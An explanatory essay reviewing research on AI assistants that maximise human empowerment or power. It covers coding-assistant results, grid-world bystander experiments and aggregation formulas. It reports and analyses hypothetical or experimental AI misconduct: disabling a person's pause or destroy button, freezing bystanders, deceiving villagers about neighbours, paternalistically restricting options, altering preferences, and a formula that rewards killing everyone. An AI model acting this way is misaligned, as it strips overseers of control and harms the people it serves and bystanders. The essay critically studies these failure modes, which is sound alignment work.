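Coding assistants built on large language models suggest the next piece of a program for the programmer to accept or reject. They often write too much, so the programmer accepts a long suggestion and then has to fix the part that was based on a wrong guess. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

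The training signal comes from finished programs. Ellis and colleagues cut a program at a random point and ask a language model how likely each further stretch of the actual text was, given only the text before the cut. They then choose the longest stretch that satisfies

−log₂ p(next i tokens | text so far) < η

where tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write, and η is a threshold. They train the assistant to write exactly this stretch and then stop. Nobody has to rate any suggestions, because the program's author has already shown what came next.

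With η = 0.32, the stretch must have a probability above about 80%. Suppose the next three tokens have probabilities of 95%, 90% and 50%. The first two together have a probability of 85.5%, so the assistant should write them. Adding the third brings the probability down to about 43%, so the assistant should leave that token to the programmer.

The assistant relies on an upper bound on the programmer's effective empowerment. The information that the programmer's next token carries about the rest of the program can't exceed the token's entropy, and the negative log probability that a language model assigns to the actual token is a rough estimate of that entropy. If the token is predictable, writing it gives the programmer little influence over the program, so the assistant can write it instead. But a token that is hard to predict may also give the programmer little influence. For example, a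 variable's name can be very hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does, but the assistant would still stop and leave it to the programmer.

The method is meant to learn from text that people wrote, but the experiments used text written by a language model. Ellis and colleagues had the model attempt 4,138 questions from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and kept its attempts whether or not they were correct.

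### What the Empower numbers measure

In the study, 18 people each worked alone on a Python problem for 25 minutes, then spent 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One assistant was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens.

Fourteen of the 18 people (78%) said they would enjoy Empower more in practice. If people had no preference and answered at random, at least 14 would choose Empower about 1.5% of the time (p = 0.015). Eleven of the 18 found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance (p = 0.240).

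People accepted 8.08% of Empower's suggestions and 6.18% of the other assistant's. Empower's rate was 31% higher, but people still rejected more than nine in ten of its suggestions. The 38% reduction was in the number of suggestions shown, about 208 per person instead of 333. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 17 accepted suggestions per person with Empower and 21 with the other assistant, so Empower interrupted people less but didn't increase the number of suggestions they used. People also deleted less of the text they accepted from Empower, 9.6 characters per suggestion instead of 12.9. These results measure preference and convenience, and Ellis and colleagues do not report whether people solved more problems with Empower.

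In some tests, a larger language model simulated the programmer, accepting or rejecting suggestions and adding up to 10 tokens of its own each time. A problem counted as solved if the finished program passed every test for it. The table shows the share of the 554 problems solved.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Empower | Trained on the next 20 tokens | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
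| Llama, 70 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama, 70 billion | Qwen, 8 billion | 21.8% | 16.7% | 18.3% |
| Llama, 70 billion | Qwen, 14 billion | 24.9% | 14.5% | 16.1% |
| Gemma, 27 billion | Llama, 8 billion | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Gemma, 27 billion | Qwen, 8 billion | 17.8% | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| Gemma, 27 billion | Qwen, 14 billion | 17.0% | 8.8% | 8.6% |

The 2025 abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, an assistant trained on the same programs without Empower's stopping rule. The closest match in the detailed results is a single comparison in the table's first row, where Empower's 28.2% is about 191% higher than the baseline's 9.7%. Training had made that baseline much worse than the untrained model, and Empower's improvement over the untrained model was 66%. Empower still did best in every row, so the evidence that its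 stopping rule helps is stronger than the evidence that it nearly triples performance. When *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* was presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, its abstract kept the 78% and 31% figures but left out the 38% and the 192%.

Ellis and colleagues say the main limitation is that all of the problems came from programming competitions. They also warn that somebody could train an assistant to increase its own empowerment instead of the user's.

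### Follow-up work in 2026

*Scaling Empowered Agents* comes closer to maximising empowerment itself in a large world, but the empowerment is the agent's own rather than a person's. One part of the system learns skills, which are ways of behaving that lead to recognisably different results. The number of skills the agent can carry out from a situation gives a lower-bound estimate of its empowerment there, and another part learns to reach situations with high estimates. In Crafter, the agents gathered resources, made tools and built houses at night, when enemies appear.

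In that game, Ji and colleagues counted only the agent's control over its inventory. If they had included health and hunger, the agent could have gained empowerment from a skill that lowered its own health. An assistant that measured its user's empowerment this way might count the user's ability to make themselves ill as an option, so designers would have to decide which kinds of control are worth having.

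*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, examines when empowerment helps with a task that nobody has specified yet. It proves that empowerment helps in worlds with a limited number of separate states, if the possible tasks favour no state over another. It also shows that in continuous worlds, a situation can have unlimited empowerment and be almost useless. For instance, a woman with a dial that has a million distinguishable settings has about 20 bits of empowerment, but the settings may differ so little that she doesn't care which she picks. Empowerment can also fail to help when some tasks are likelier than others, which is normal for people.

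Heitzig and Potham had already criticised the standard measure for ignoring whether people attain their goals and the limits of human rationality. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, proved how badly an assistant could go wrong as a result. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The assistant can give her one of two things:

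- A board with seven switches that affect none of her goals. At each step she can flip one switch or do nothing, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits.
- The ability to attain whichever goal she has. She can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none of them, which makes 13 possible histories, or about 3.70 bits.

An assistant that maximises her empowerment gives her the switches, and she can no longer attain any of her goals. Adding switches or steps makes the gap as large as you like. Her effective empowerment wouldn't be higher with the board if she ignored switches that were no use to her, because her actions would then carry no information through them. But if someone always takes the same route to the same goal, her effective empowerment is 0 even though she gets exactly what she wants.

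### What the tests asked of the assistants

The tests show that an assistant can help one user with a task without knowing the user's goal, at least when the main obstacle is a blocked path, an unstable machine or a suggestion that is too long. Most of the users were programs. The two studies with real people had 38 participants in total, who played a game or solved a short programming problem.

No test let the assistant gain by removing a person. The assistants could move blocks, fire thrusters, carry onions or suggest code, and they always needed the user present to score well. The game of tag came closest, because the helpers gained by keeping the pursuers away from the leader. But the pursuers were programs, and the helpers could only get in their way. None of the four objectives counted harm to anyone except the user. Yang and colleagues later measured this harm to others.

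No test checked whether an assistant would protect its user's life, and some approximations would give it no reason to. The variance of end states would give a high score to an unconscious person drifting down a fast river, because small random differences would carry her to very different places. ESR's estimate, if accurate, would give her 0, since she isn't taking any actions. Empower's measure applies only to text, so it gives the assistant no reason to keep the author alive.

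## Whether maximum empowerment is good for the person empowered

Suppose an AI has been successfully trained to maximize only one woman's empowerment, estimates that empowerment accurately, and affects nobody else. It would have a strong reason to keep her alive, but she might not want the life it steered her towards. It might keep her options open without ever letting her use them, like the lunar lander copilot that hovered instead of landing.

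### Options she never uses

A student who can enter any of eight careers has 3 bits of empowerment over her career. Once she becomes a doctor and can't change careers, she has 0. An AI with the objective of keeping her empowerment high would therefore do better if she stayed undecided.

It couldn't achieve this by blocking her applications, because she couldn't enter any of the careers and would already have 0 bits. It would do better to leave all eight open and persuade her to put off the decision, perhaps by repeatedly suggesting another course to take first. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, bases his main objection on this. People want power largely to exchange it for other things, such as friendship, beauty and fun. An AI that values only the power has a reason to prevent the exchange, and even to stop people wanting to make it.

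Jacob Cannell replies that most spending exchanges one kind of power for another. Someone who pays for an evening out with friends has less money but closer friendships, and a tourist who takes a submarine trip gains knowledge and a good story. He accepts that some spending, such as on an expensive meal eaten alone at home, only reduces a person's options.

He also attributes the copilot's hovering to the game's short length. A real pilot has limited fuel and hopes to live for years after landing, so an AI that looked far enough ahead would help her land. The same reply applies to many career choices, since a doctor can do things that an undecided student can't. It doesn't apply to choices that people value partly because they rule out alternatives, such as a promise to stay with one person for life.

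Cannell's other suggestion is a deadline. If an AI aims only to maximize people's power in 2048, its objective doesn't depend on how they use that power in 2049. Byrnes agrees that this would solve the problem he raised. But the AI would still discourage spending until 2048, and afterwards it would have no reason to protect anyone. Cannell would replace the single date with a continuous schedule based on how much people themselves value the near future relative to the distant future.

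Stephen Zhao considered doing research on human empowerment but decided against it, partly because of this problem. He thinks the time limit would be hard to set. If it is too short, the AI ignores long-term consequences, and if it is too long, the AI never lets people spend their money.

### Enjoyment and relief from pain

Suppose the woman has a constant headache that doesn't stop her from doing anything. A painkiller would cure it but make her too drowsy to drive. The drug reduces her options, so the AI would rather she went without it.

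Byrnes rejects Cannell's view that drives such as play are mostly forms of empowerment. He argues that people want to have fun and avoid suffering for their own sake, regardless of why those desires evolved. He points out that baby mice run from an approaching bird the first time they see one, and that young animals play-fight long before the practice could help them in a real fight. Rats play even after researchers have removed the cortex, the outer part of the brain. It is hard to believe that these animals have worked out that playing will make them more powerful. Cannell responds with the example of his own dog and cat, which have invented a chasing game. He thinks the cat runs away because it has learned that it can't do much once the dog has pinned it down.

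Judging the objective doesn't require settling whether every pleasure evolved because it led to power. Even if it did, it may not lead to power in new conditions. Byrnes imagines a system of contracts that helps people cooperate better than trust and friendship do. An AI might introduce the contracts and remove those feelings, which would give people more options but leave them without friends.

In Cannell's mixed design, the AI also learns what people want in the short term. This would probably protect friendship, but only as well as the AI had learned those wants. Byrnes suspects that a good enough account of human wants would make the empowerment objective unnecessary, because an AI that wanted people to flourish would already give them power to help them do so.

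### Choosing to have fewer options

People sometimes give up options on purpose. Zhao mentions environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree, and considers suicide the clearest example. A patient may refuse a treatment that would keep her alive because she has had enough of hospitals. An AI that maximizes her empowerment would oppose her decision, because death would end that empowerment.

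Cannell thinks that a fully aligned AI should prevent suicide. He imagines a happy man named Bob who becomes suicidal when a cosmic ray gives him a small brain tumour. Bob would have wanted someone to prevent this, and even afterwards he would probably accept a cure for whatever was making him want to die. The argument is strong when the suffering is treatable, but much weaker for a patient with an incurable illness who has wanted to die for years. Several countries allow assisted death for such patients.

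Cannell concedes that an AI maximising only one person's empowerment would never want her to give up. He adds that the AI might already have made her so powerful that its wishes no longer mattered. But then she could refuse treatment only if she could overrule the AI.

Zhao considers an AI with two modes, one that widens a person's options and one that helps her carry out a decision. The AI would have to recognise when she had made up her mind, so it would again need to judge what she wants.

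### Protection that becomes confinement

The AI has no reason to lock a person in a padded room, but milder restrictions can increase her empowerment. Cannell counts a fence that stops a child falling down the stairs as empowering, because a fall could kill or disable the child. He says the AI should rely on its own understanding of the danger, since the child doesn't know what the fence is for. A sufficiently capable AI might see adults the same way.

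Suppose a woman has 1,024 options, or 10 bits of empowerment, and a sixteenth of them involve climbing mountains. If climbing carries a 1% risk of death, her expected empowerment is 99% of 10 bits, or 9.90. Without climbing, she would have 960 options, or 9.91 bits, so an AI maximizing her empowerment would stop her climbing. If motorcycling carries the same risk and makes up a sixteenth of the remaining options, the AI would stop that too. It would remove eight such activities before the lost options outweighed the extra safety, which would leave her with about 611 options.

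This happens because empowerment is measured in bits, which are logarithmic. Losing a few options barely lowers the empowerment of someone who has many, but death always reduces it to zero. The woman may see the choice quite differently if she lives for climbing, and an AI that ignores what she wants can't make an exception for that.

### Changing the person

The AI could also give her more options by changing her. Byrnes imagines that it could spend Monday earning money to give her on Tuesday, or brainwashing her into being better at getting money herself. He doesn't see how the formula would reliably favour the first. Later, an AI that helped people upgrade their minds might replace their desire for beauty or friendship with a desire for power.

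Cannell answers that an AI much smarter than people would find it easier to earn the money itself. He adds that it would have to preserve the woman's identity, because replacing her with someone else would not empower her. But this requirement protects only the traits the AI uses to identify her. If it identifies her by her memories and body, it could leave both intact and still change what she cares about. To prevent that, Cannell relies on a conservative definition of the humans to be empowered and on what the AI has learned about their short-term wants.

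To solve the problem, designers would need to distinguish guidance from manipulation, since forbidding all influence would also rule out teaching. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that the way people ordinarily make this distinction is incoherent, because it depends on mistaken intuitions about free will. If so, an AI that learned the distinction from people would learn something too confused to rely on.

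### Control over things that don't matter

Cutting an apple into eight pieces gives someone more things to pick up, but she can no longer choose a whole apple. Whether her empowerment rises or falls depends on which of these changes the designer includes in the description of the world.

A critic of Cannell's proposal imagined an AI that puts a person in front of a machine that encrypts whatever she types and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Her empowerment is enormous because everything she types affects the outcome, but she can't tell what to type to get a universe she would like.

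### Counting attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham avoid this problem by measuring whether a person would get what she was trying to get. For each goal she might have, they define her capability C in a situation s:

C(s) = 1 if she has already attained the goal

C(s) = γ × the average of C over the situations that may come next, if she hasn't

If everything ends before she attains the goal, C is 0. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so a goal counts for a little less if it takes longer to attain. The average depends on what the AI will do and on what she would do if she had that goal, including her mistakes. Her individual power, in bits, is then

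I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s)ᶻ

where the sum runs over all her possible goals. The number z is greater than 1, so goals she can attain reliably count for more. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier version of the paper, compare a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. If z is 2, the certain outcomes give her log₂ (1 + 1), or 1 bit. The coin tosses have four possible results, and she can get any of them with a probability of one half, so they give her log₂ (4 × ¼), or 0 bits.

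The encrypting machine scores very badly on this measure. If it can produce 1,024 universes and she can only type at random, her capability for each one is 1/1,024 and her power is −10 bits, even though her empowerment is 10 bits. The AI would gain by telling her what the keys do.

The preference for reliability can also go against what she wants. If the AI chose the student's career at random, each of the eight careers would have a probability of 1/8 and her power would be −3 bits. If it simply made her a dentist, her power would be 0 bits. The AI would therefore rather make her a dentist, but if she wanted any of the other seven careers, she would be better off with the random choice.

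Trivial goals remain a problem. If the list of possible goals distinguishes 100 colours for her kettle but only two states of her health, control over the colour counts for 6.6 bits and control over her health for 1. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that goals with many variations can distort the measure, and suggest that the AI could learn which goals she is likely to have and give those more weight. The more it did this, the more it would act like an ordinary assistant, and the more harm it could do by guessing her goals wrongly.

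### How many options to offer

An AI that maximised empowerment would offer a person as many distinct options as it could. Heitzig and Potham show that theirs would stop, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. In their model, someone choosing from k options picks the one she wants with probability

eᵇ/(eᵇ + k − 1)

where b is her degree of rationality. If b is 0, she picks at random, and if b is very large, she almost never makes a mistake. Her power is log₂ k plus z times the logarithm of this probability. Adding an option increases the first term and reduces the second, and the best balance is at about

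k = (eᵇ − 1)/(z − 1)

If b and z are both 2, this gives 6.4, so the AI would offer six options. Here is how her empowerment and power change with the length of the menu.

| Options | Chance of getting what she wants | Empowerment (bits) | Power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 60% | 2.58 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 28% | 4.32 | 0.65 |
| 41 | 16% | 5.36 | about 0 |
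| 100 | 7% | 6.64 | −1.05 |

By this measure, a menu of 41 options is no better for her than no choice. But even with the best menu, she gets what she wants only 60% of the time. If z stays at 2, that figure falls towards 50% for more rational people, because the AI responds to their better judgement by adding options. A person who already knows what she wants would be happier with a short menu that includes it, but the AI doesn't know which options to include.

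The menu also depends on how rational the AI thinks she is. If b is really 4, the best menu has about 54 options. An AI that underestimated her and offered six options would reduce her power from 3.8 bits to 2.3. This could lead to a new kind of paternalism, in which an AI withholds options because it expects her to choose badly, even if none of them is dangerous.

Raising b from 2 to 4 increases her power with the best menu from 1.1 to 3.8 bits. The AI therefore has a reason to help her think more clearly, as Heitzig and Potham intend. It could explain the options or let her get some sleep, but altering her brain would count equally in the formula.

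### Asking before acting

Suppose the woman wants the AI to do either A or B, and she makes the wrong choice 10% of the time. If the AI obeys her first order, it does the wrong thing just as often. Asking her to confirm catches most of these errors, but it takes time, and if she mistakenly fails to confirm a correct order, they have to start again.

Heitzig and Potham calculate her capability when the AI requires k matching answers in a row, counting the original order as the first:

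C = γᵏpₖ/(1 − γᵏqₖ)

Here pₖ is the chance that all k answers are right, and qₖ is the chance that they are mixed, in which case she starts again. With γ = 0.99, her capability is 0.891 if the AI obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks once and 0.958 if it asks twice. The AI therefore asks once, which reduces the chance of a wrong action from 10% to about 1.2%.

It doesn't always ask more often when people make more mistakes. By the same formula, it wouldn't ask at all if she erred 1% of the time, and it would ask twice if she erred 30% of the time. At 49% it again wouldn't ask, because it would learn almost nothing from her confirmations.

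This calculation assumes that the AI cares only about her power when she gives the order. If it also cared about her later power, it would have another reason to delay anything irreversible, which is the student's problem again. Heitzig and Potham expect the AI to obey eventually because she can't attain a goal that it never lets her reach. Their argument rules out permanent refusal, but the AI could still keep her waiting for a long time.

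Their AI would also make binding commitments about how it will behave, such as how it will respond to a particular command, because the person can plan better if she knows what it will do. If it could give her only a limited number of buttons, it would assign a different behaviour to each, label them accordingly, and choose the set that helped with the widest range of goals. An AI that maximised channel capacity would have no reason to make such commitments, because channel capacity does not depend on what she believes.

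### Pausing and destroying the AI

A person's control over an AI depends heavily on whether she can stop it. Heitzig and Potham analyse a model in which the AI can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. A working pause button gives her one more bit of power, because she can choose whether the AI runs, but she loses its help while it is paused.

For most settings of the model, the AI leaves the pause button on and turns the destroy button off. In the paper's numerical illustration, the AI's help is worth 10 bits, and it allows pausing if it expects the person to pause it less than about one time in eleven. It leaves the destroy button working only if it expects her to almost never use it, because pressing it would permanently end the AI's help.

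The more useful the AI is, the more the person loses by pausing it, so the less often it can let her do so. Yet people would most want to be able to stop a very capable AI. The AI in the model also assumes that the pause button is pressed with a fixed probability, and never treats a press as evidence that it has made a mistake. If a real AI estimated that probability from experience, it could disable the button because people had begun to distrust it and pause it more often.

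Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that such refusals are undesirable, since the AI refuses only when its measure shows that people would lose power. That is reasonable if the measure and the AI's world model are accurate, but people are most likely to want to destroy an AI when they think the measure or the model is wrong. Heitzig and Potham also warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate world model, leading to wishful thinking, and call for independent attempts to find flaws in the whole approach. The binding commitments don't solve this problem, because the AI would commit to what it already considered best, which could include keeping the destroy button off.

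Similarly, the AI would give her something she could use to harm herself only if it thought she most probably wouldn't use it that way. An AI that reasoned like this about medical treatment would let a patient refuse only if it expected her to accept, which is a much weaker right than patients have now.

Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that it has a small chance of breaking down or turning into an agent that minimises human power. That assumption would give it a reason to keep people from depending on it too much, and might also give it a reason to leave them some way of destroying it.

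Ram Potham has also proposed, with Max Harms, an objective that deals with shutdown more directly (Potham and Harms, 2025). The AI would empower designated people to guide, correct and control it. It would try to preserve itself only when that helped them stay in control, so it should let them destroy it. Researchers call an AI that accepts such correction corrigible. According to Wilbin's summary of an interview with Harms, developers would reward models for being willing to shut themselves down or give up power, and would give them no moral values or separate goal of avoiding harm. A person could stop such an AI much more easily than one that maximises her power in general. But it would have less reason to protect her when she hadn't asked it to, and it would have no objection of its own if she told it to hurt somebody else.

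## What happens when there are many humans

An AI that empowers only one woman has no reason of its own to protect anybody else. Salge and Polani describe control over a shared part of the world as a limited resource. Suppose the woman shares a house with a lodger, and the heating has eight settings. If only she can turn the dial, she has 3 bits of control over the temperature and he has none. The AI would maximise her empowerment by keeping him away from the dial.

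Unlike the dial, many things can benefit both of them. If the assistant clears snow from the path, for example, they can both get out. But the lodger can also reduce her empowerment by being unpredictable. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* treats everyone else's actions as noise that interferes with the effects of an agent's own. If the lodger sometimes bumps into her and sends her the wrong way, her choices have less effect on where she ends up. The assistant could prevent this equally well by locking him in his room or killing him. Like an AI that maximised its own empowerment, the assistant would have a reason to keep him alive only if he added more options than he took away, for instance by driving her into town.

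The same paper simulates two motorised pendulums joined at the tips by an elastic cord. Each motor acts to increase its control over its own pendulum's angle. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to swing upright and hold the other down. When the motors were about equally strong, both pendulums could get upright, but each generally had less control than a dominant one did. In another simulation, 99 members of a flock of 100 acted to increase one leader's control over its direction. They lined up with one another while the leader moved the opposite way, giving up their own freedom of direction to increase the leader's.

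### Bystanders in 400 grid worlds

Yang and colleagues tested how often an assistant harms a bystander without being told to. Their worlds are five-by-five grids containing walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and the user's assistant. The user and the bystander are programs that each walk to a goal square, score a point and then get a new goal elsewhere. Boxes block them both. The assistant gets no reward for anything that happens to the bystander.

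They trained two kinds of assistant. One maximised the user's effective empowerment. To estimate this, the researchers tried each of the user's possible next moves, let everybody move at random for two more steps, and measured how much the first move revealed about where the user ended up. The other kind, which they call goal inference, earned its reward by helping the user reach the current goal. (According to an appendix, this assistant could observe the goal, so it had an easier job than the name suggests.)

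After training, they compared the bystander's empowerment over a whole game with what it would have been if the assistant had moved at random. If it was lower, they counted the bystander as disempowered. They did this in 100 random layouts for each of four levels of capability.

| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered, empowerment assistant | Bystander disempowered, goal-inference assistant |
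|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the objectives could easily be due to chance in the first two rows, but almost certainly aren't in the last two. Greater capability didn't always mean more harm, and the empowerment assistants did the least harm when they were most capable. Yang and colleagues suspect that an assistant able to move any box has more ways to help its user and so gets in the bystander's way less often.

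They then watched games from the layouts where bystanders had lost the most. An assistant that could only push boxes would shove them towards the bystander's goal, be unable to pull them back, and stand on the goal for the rest of the game. One that could also pull sometimes built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it until the user came that way. In another layout, a bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box that trapped it, because the user's goals never appeared in that corner.

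That last case depends on the comparison with a random assistant, which moves boxes around and will sometimes free a trapped bystander by luck. An assistant that merely ignores the bystander can therefore count as disempowering it. If Yang and colleagues had compared their assistants with one that did nothing, some of these layouts would probably not have been counted. The percentages also combine small and large losses, and the worlds were cramped, since the program that generated them looked for starting squares where boxes could hem the user in. The results are good evidence that the problem is common in tight spaces and that the choice of objective affects it, but they can't be used to estimate how often a household robot would do the same.

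Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when such losses add up. Suppose that each action of a certain kind helps the user but takes at least 0.1 bits from the bystander, and that an assistant takes 30 more of these actions than the random assistant would. If its other actions give the bystander back at most 2 bits, the bystander ends up at least 1 bit worse off. The theorem is close to simple arithmetic, but it traces the problem to how often the assistant takes such actions, which a different objective can change even if the layout stays the same.

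### The power to freeze

The most capable assistants could freeze the bystander for three steps at any time. With this power, goal-inference assistants disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts, up from 58% without it. The rate for empowerment assistants fell from 31% to 27%, a change small enough to be chance. The gap between the two objectives therefore grew from 27 percentage points to 69.

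In the games that Yang and colleagues examined, the goal-inference assistant froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. They attribute this to the assistant treating the bystander's movements as interference with the user's progress, which freezing stops. The empowerment assistant's reward is calculated as if the bystander moves at random, so that assistant gains less from freezing the bystander.

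If this hypothesis is right, the assistant held back because of how the researchers estimated empowerment, and the result is less reassuring about empowerment than it looks. An assistant that calculated the user's empowerment exactly would notice that a motionless bystander, like a motionless lodger, can't knock her off course, so it might freeze people too. The bystanders also never learned to keep their distance or fight back, as people would.

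### Rewarding the assistant for both people

The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's. Yang and colleagues trace the idea to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020), which helped agents coordinate by using a related quantity, the influence one agent's action can have on another's later action.

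The researchers also tested a joint objective, the equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, in 110 further layouts where a player had to pick up a key before entering the goal. An assistant that empowered only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Bystanders also scored more points, but users scored significantly fewer.

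Whether that loss is a fault depends on whom the assistant is supposed to serve. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that gives up some of its user's reward may be better aligned with society as a whole. A customer choosing between two assistants might disagree. Yang and colleagues add that nobody knows the right weights, and that with many bystanders the assistant would have to know what each of them can do.

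Giving everyone a separate assistant wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that maximising each member's empowerment doesn't automatically maximise the group's joint empowerment. For example, if answering a message uses energy, an agent may refuse to answer, which reduces the sender's influence. Two assistants serving different users could similarly keep overriding each other's settings on a shared thermostat.

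### An aggregate that protects the least powerful

Even with the right information, adding up bits is a poor way to protect people. The total is 4 bits whether two people have 2 bits each or one has 4 and the other has none. If each started with 2 bits, an AI that maximised the total would take away all of one person's options if this gave the other more than 2 extra bits.

Heitzig and Potham combine people's power differently:

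P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

Here I is one person's power in bits, calculated from the goals she can attain, and the sum runs over all the people who count. The number ξ (xi) is greater than zero and sets how strongly the AI's objective penalizes inequality.

At ξ = 1, a person who can attain any one of k goals for certain adds 1/k to the sum. Someone with one option adds 1, someone with two adds a half, and someone with a million adds a millionth. Because of the minus sign, the AI's objective increases as the sum shrinks. Helping the person with a million options can lower the sum by at most a millionth, while giving a second option to the person who has one lowers it by a half. If two people have 2 bits each, P is 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has 0, P is about −0.09, so the AI would choose the equal pair.

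Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of requirements. One is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises P, as long as the stronger person doesn't end up the weaker of the two. Another is that some losses to one person are too great for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset. A third, which matters for deaths and births, is that adding an all-powerful person leaves P unchanged.

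They also prove how far the formula protects a person's last choice. If k is no more than 2^ξ − 1, raising k other people from 1 bit to any level can't make up for taking one person from 1 bit to 0. At ξ = 2, the largest such k is 3. Four people with 1 bit each add a quarter apiece, so the sum is 1. If the AI takes away one person's last choice, that person alone adds 1, and the other three still add something above zero, however powerful they become. The sum therefore rises, and P falls.

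The guarantee fails with a fifth person. The sum starts at 1.25, and the AI can lower it by giving four people more than four options each (2 bits) instead of two, so it would do this even if it left the fifth person with no choice at all.

For a population of eight billion, the guarantee would need a ξ of about 33, which leads to absurd results. To raise one person from 1 bit to 1.1 bits, the AI would be willing to cut everyone else on Earth from a million options to just over four.

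People who already have many options have less to gain at someone else's expense. Suppose eight billion people have 20 bits each, or about a million options. At ξ = 1, the AI would reduce one person to 0 bits if this gave everyone else about 137 more options each. At ξ = 2, no gain to the others would be enough, because together they add less than 0.01 to the sum, while the victim would add 1. If everyone had only 10 bits, ξ would have to be above about 3.3 to give the same protection. A person's safety therefore depends on how much power everyone else has, as well as on the ξ the designers choose.

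Smaller trades remain possible. In the 2025 version of the paper, Heitzig and Potham calculate that with ξ = 1, the AI could take one option from a person who had many if it gave at least two to another person who had equally many. If the other person already had twice as many, the AI would have to give them at least five.

An appendix to the 2026 version suggests using the aggregate as a limit instead of a goal. The AI would serve its user, but only through actions that didn't reduce people's aggregate power in the long run. This could protect the bystanders in the grid worlds. If a user and a bystander each have 2 bits, P is 1 at ξ = 1. If the assistant permanently held the bystander at 0 bits, P would be below 0 however much power the user gained, so the limit would forbid doing this.

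An AI that manages several people also has a new reason to deceive them. Heitzig and Potham warn that it might create false beliefs about how others will behave if those beliefs would help people attain more of their goals. For example, villagers who expect their neighbours to overfish a lake will probably overfish it themselves, so the AI might falsely tell each of them that the others are holding back. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the gap between how people expect one another to behave and how the AI expects them to behave.

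Nobody can yet say how such an AI would treat a real population. In an experiment in the 2025 paper, a robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the way in all five training runs. But there was only one human in that world, so the robot never had to weigh one person's power against another's.

### Deaths and births

The formula doesn't specify what happens to the sum when somebody dies. Take the two people with 2 bits each again, with ξ = 1, so that P is 1. If one of them dies and the AI stops counting the dead, the sum falls from a half to a quarter and P rises to 2. By this measure, the death is an improvement. If the dead person stays in the sum at 0 bits, the sum rises to 1.25 and P falls to −0.32. (In the current version of the measure, nobody's power can be below 0 bits, because the present state of the world always satisfies at least one possible goal. The negative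 values in earlier examples counted only goals that the person had yet to attain.)

Births cause the opposite problem. Every person with finite power adds something to the sum, so every new person lowers P. A third person with 2 bits brings it down from 1 to 0.42. If the third person were instead a newborn, who can do almost nothing, P would fall to about −0.58.

When N people have the same power, the formula simplifies to P = ξI − log₂ N. Doubling the population lowers P by 1 bit, and halving it raises P by 1 bit if the dead no longer count. At ξ = 1, eight billion people with a million options each give a P of about −13. A single survivor in a cell with no choices gives a higher P, 0. If nobody is left, the sum is zero and P is infinite. An AI that maximised P and dropped the dead from the sum would therefore have the strongest possible reason to kill everyone, even though its designers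 built it to protect the weak.

The same thing can happen over time. Heitzig and Potham's measure of long-term power adds up a similar positive term for each moment and again puts a minus sign in front. Suppose P is 1 every year and, for simplicity, later years count as much as earlier ones. With their remaining settings at 1, a history that ends after one year scores 1, and one that lasts ten years scores −2.32. To avoid rewarding an early end, the AI's model has to keep running after everybody has died and count each dead person at 0 bits.

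Heitzig and Potham use a fixed set of humans and don't propose removing people from it when they die. In their conclusion, they say that population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist, is likely to become an issue at a very large scale. But any designer who applied the formula to real people would have to decide who is in the set. Here is how P changes at ξ = 1 under three possible answers.

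| Who is in the sum | At the start | One of the two dies | A child is born and has 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever is alive at the time | 1 | 2 | 0.42 |
| The two people alive at the start | 1 | −0.32 | 1 |
| Those two and one possible child, at 0 bits until born | −0.58 | −1.17 | 0.42 |

Listing only the people alive at the start protects them best, but their children would matter to the AI only through the parents' goals, such as being able to raise a family. Once everyone on the list had died, P would stay the same whatever the AI did, so the AI would have no reason to protect anyone then living. Listing possible people avoids this, but it gives the AI a reason to bring every one of them into existence, and nobody knows how long that list should be.

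### Other ways of adding people up

The two simplest alternatives are a plain sum of bits and the power of the weakest person. They give these results on the same case, with ξ = 1 in the last column.

| Situation | Sum | Minimum | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people with 2 bits each | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| One dies and no longer counts | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One dies and counts at 0 bits | 2 | 0 | −0.32 |
| A third person is born and has 2 bits | 6 | 2 | 0.42 |
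| A third person is born and has 1 bit | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| One has 4 bits and the other 0 | 4 | 0 | −0.09 |

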